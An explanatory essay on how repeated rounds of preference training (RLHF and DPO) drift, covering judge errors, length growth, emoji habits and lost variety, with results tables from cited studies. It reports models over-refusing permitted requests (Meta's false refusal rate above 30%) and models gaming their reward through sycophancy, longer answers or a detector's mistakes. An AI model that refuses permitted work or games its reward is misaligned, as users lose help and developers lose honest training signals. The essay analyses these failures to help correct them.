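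This works well when the outcome is easy to simulate, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Outcomes are harder to simulate for advice about a career or an illness, because the effects may take years to appear.

Expert judges can help even if they label only some of the pairs. In the 60% example, replacing more than a sixth of the labels with correct ones makes the right answer win most comparisons. Replacing a quarter cuts the wrong answer's share of wins to 45%, and at a KL coefficient of 0.1 the ideal policy then writes the wrong answer 12% of the time. This assumes the experts judge the pairs where ordinary judges go wrong, and developers may not know which pairs those are.

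An independent audit can help find labelling errors. Experts with the source material and plenty of time can rejudge a random sample of pairs and record where they disagree with the original labels. If 5% of labels favour a wrong answer, a sample of 400 pairs is enough to estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. Auditors who work under the same instructions and time limits as the original labellers may repeat their mistakes.

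There is little direct evidence that better judges would help. Wen and colleagues suggest more skilled judges and help from AI, but they tested neither. Their programmers spent slightly longer judging each program after RLHF, 558 seconds instead of 540, and still made more mistakes. That difference is too small to show the effect of spending an hour on each program. The best reason to expect better judges to help is that accuracy rose in both experiments where the training signal was informed by the facts.

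A developer can also correct a known bias directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a policy more sycophantic. If the confident wrong answer in the 60% example is also the one that agrees with the user, the penalty is 0.41 points, equal to the gap in the scores. They did not test the penalty in training, though they cite an earlier study in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The method needs a detector for agreement with false beliefs, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

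### Why do answers keep getting longer?

A slight preference for length can have a large effect. Suppose a policy's answers average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, and people prefer an answer that is 50 tokens longer 55% of the time. That preference is worth 0.2 reward points, or 0.004 per token. If lengths follow a bell curve, the ideal policy's average shifts by

$$\frac{\text{reward per token}\times\text{variance of length}}{\text{KL coefficient}} = \frac{0.004\times 2{,}500}{0.1} = 100 \text{ tokens}$$

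The first round therefore raises the average to 300 tokens. If each later round starts from the previous policy and nothing else changes, the average reaches 400 and then 500. If each round restarts from the SFT model, the average is 300 each time, unless the developer also fine-tunes the policy on the previous version's long answers.

Unlike a frozen reward model, new human labels may stop the drift toward longer answers, because people who like a slightly longer answer may dislike one that is twice as long.

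In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured the drift over three rounds of DPO, each continuing from the last, with a frozen reward model. They compared ordinary DPO with a version that penalised length from the second round onwards. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates against a version of GPT-4 whose answers averaged about 2,000 characters.

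| Policy | Raw win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.4% | 17.7% | 1,376 |
| Three ordinary rounds | 57.6% | 45.5% | About 5,600 |
| One round, before any penalty | 30.5% | 29.4% | 2,058 |
| Two rounds, penalty in the second | 41.7% | 42.1% | 1,938 |
| Three rounds, penalty in the last two | 50.3% | 50.5% | 2,045 |

The penalty changes the DPO loss to

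$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta m + \alpha(\ell_c-\ell_r)\big)$$

where m is the usual DPO difference in log-ratios, ℓ_c and ℓ_r are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers in tokens, and α is 0.02. At the start of a round m is zero, and every pair in ordinary DPO has a weight of 0.5. With the penalty, a winner that is 100 tokens longer than the loser has a weight of 0.12, while one that is 100 tokens shorter has a weight of 0.88. The policy therefore learns most from answers that won despite being short.

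Even with a length penalty, the policy scored lower on Arena-Hard after three rounds (20.7%) than one-shot DPO did (22.1%), though higher than after three rounds without the penalty (18.1%). The penalised policy's score on school mathematics problems also fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third.

*AIPO* (2024) likewise found that more rounds of training on model-generated preferences improved performance but increased models' tendency to win by writing longer answers. This bias also appears in one-shot training. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a single run of DPO produced answers that were on average much longer than both the preferred and the rejected answers in its training data. A length penalty brought them close to the SFT model's length.

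Response length does not always grow out of control, even without a length penalty. Over three rounds of ordinary DPO in *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), the raw win rate rose from 38.6% to 40.7% and then 40.8%, and stayed slightly below the length-adjusted rate throughout. The last round barely improved either rate.

Meta kept the average length of its AI characters' answers between about 50 and 65 tokens through 15 versions. Before training the reward model, it filtered out pairs of answers that differed too much in length or emoji count. Emoji use nevertheless rose sharply in V11 and V12. Meta then changed its annotation guidelines and data to reduce it, but the share of answers with emojis was still more than three times as high in V15 as in V1.

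One reason a stylistic habit may grow during training is that the policy copies the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so it could not reward them. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, which the researchers attribute to this copying.

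This route matters especially in a repeated loop, because the previous model version wrote its side of those conversations. A habit can therefore return through the prompts even after the developer has removed it from the reward. Meta responded by removing repeated phrases from both the prompts and the fine-tuning data, and such phrases became 60% less common in live conversations.

Repeated rounds can also help, because a problem measured in one version can be corrected in a later one, which one-shot training doesn't allow. In Meta's internal tests, the false refusal rate rose above 30% in V5 and V6, then settled at around 20% by V15. On users' prompts, it fell from over 20% to under 5%.

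### Why do responses become more alike?

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the RLHF objective rewards each response separately and doesn't reward variety. Suppose one poem scores 0.3 points higher than another, so that people prefer it only 57% of the time. If the starting policy is equally likely to write either, the ideal policy at a KL coefficient of 0.1 is about 20 times as likely to write the higher-scoring poem. A single round of RLHF therefore already reduces variety, but if a second round continues from that policy with the same scores, the ratio rises to about 400 to 1.

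When a policy's answers become less varied, the next batch of labels also becomes less informative. A policy that writes ten kinds of answer equally often produces two different kinds in 90% of pairs. If training raises one kind to 90% of answers and the others share the rest equally, only 19% of pairs differ. A batch of 10,000 comparisons then costs the same but contains about 1,900 that could show which kind people prefer, down from 9,000.

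*DIVE* (2025) describes this loss as accumulating over rounds. Measurements of variety in text after each round are scarce, and results from other fields do not all show a loss. *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (2025) trained a model to add geometric constraints to engineering sketches. It generated eight outputs for each sketch and counted how often an output differed from all the others:

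| Training method | Unique outputs |
|---|---|
| SFT | 46.7% |
| Iterative DPO | 52.8% |
| Repeated fine-tuning on the model's successful outputs | 62.8% |
| Three reinforcement learning algorithms | 32.1% to 35.8% |

Both methods that trained in rounds produced more variety than the SFT model they started from, while reinforcement learning produced less. Repeating the loop therefore does not always reduce variety, and the training algorithm may matter more than the repetition. But the preferences depended on whether a sketch was properly constrained, and many different outputs can meet that standard. Human judges with a favourite style might have narrowed the range.

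The usual remedy is to collect responses from a pool of models, as Apple did and as Nie and colleagues did. In the example with ten kinds of answer, pairing the narrow policy with the original one raises the share of pairs containing two different kinds from 19% to 90%. *DIVE* samples more responses to each question and keeps those from all earlier rounds, so the developer can choose varied pairs without generating everything again. Llama 2 regained its ability to rhyme after its training reused old responses, which is some evidence for doing so.

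New prompts help when responses are alike because the task has become too easy, but they will not help a policy that answers every request in the same style. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) found that iterative DPO stalled as fewer problems produced both good and bad answers. Using a different fifth of the problems in each round led to consistent gains.
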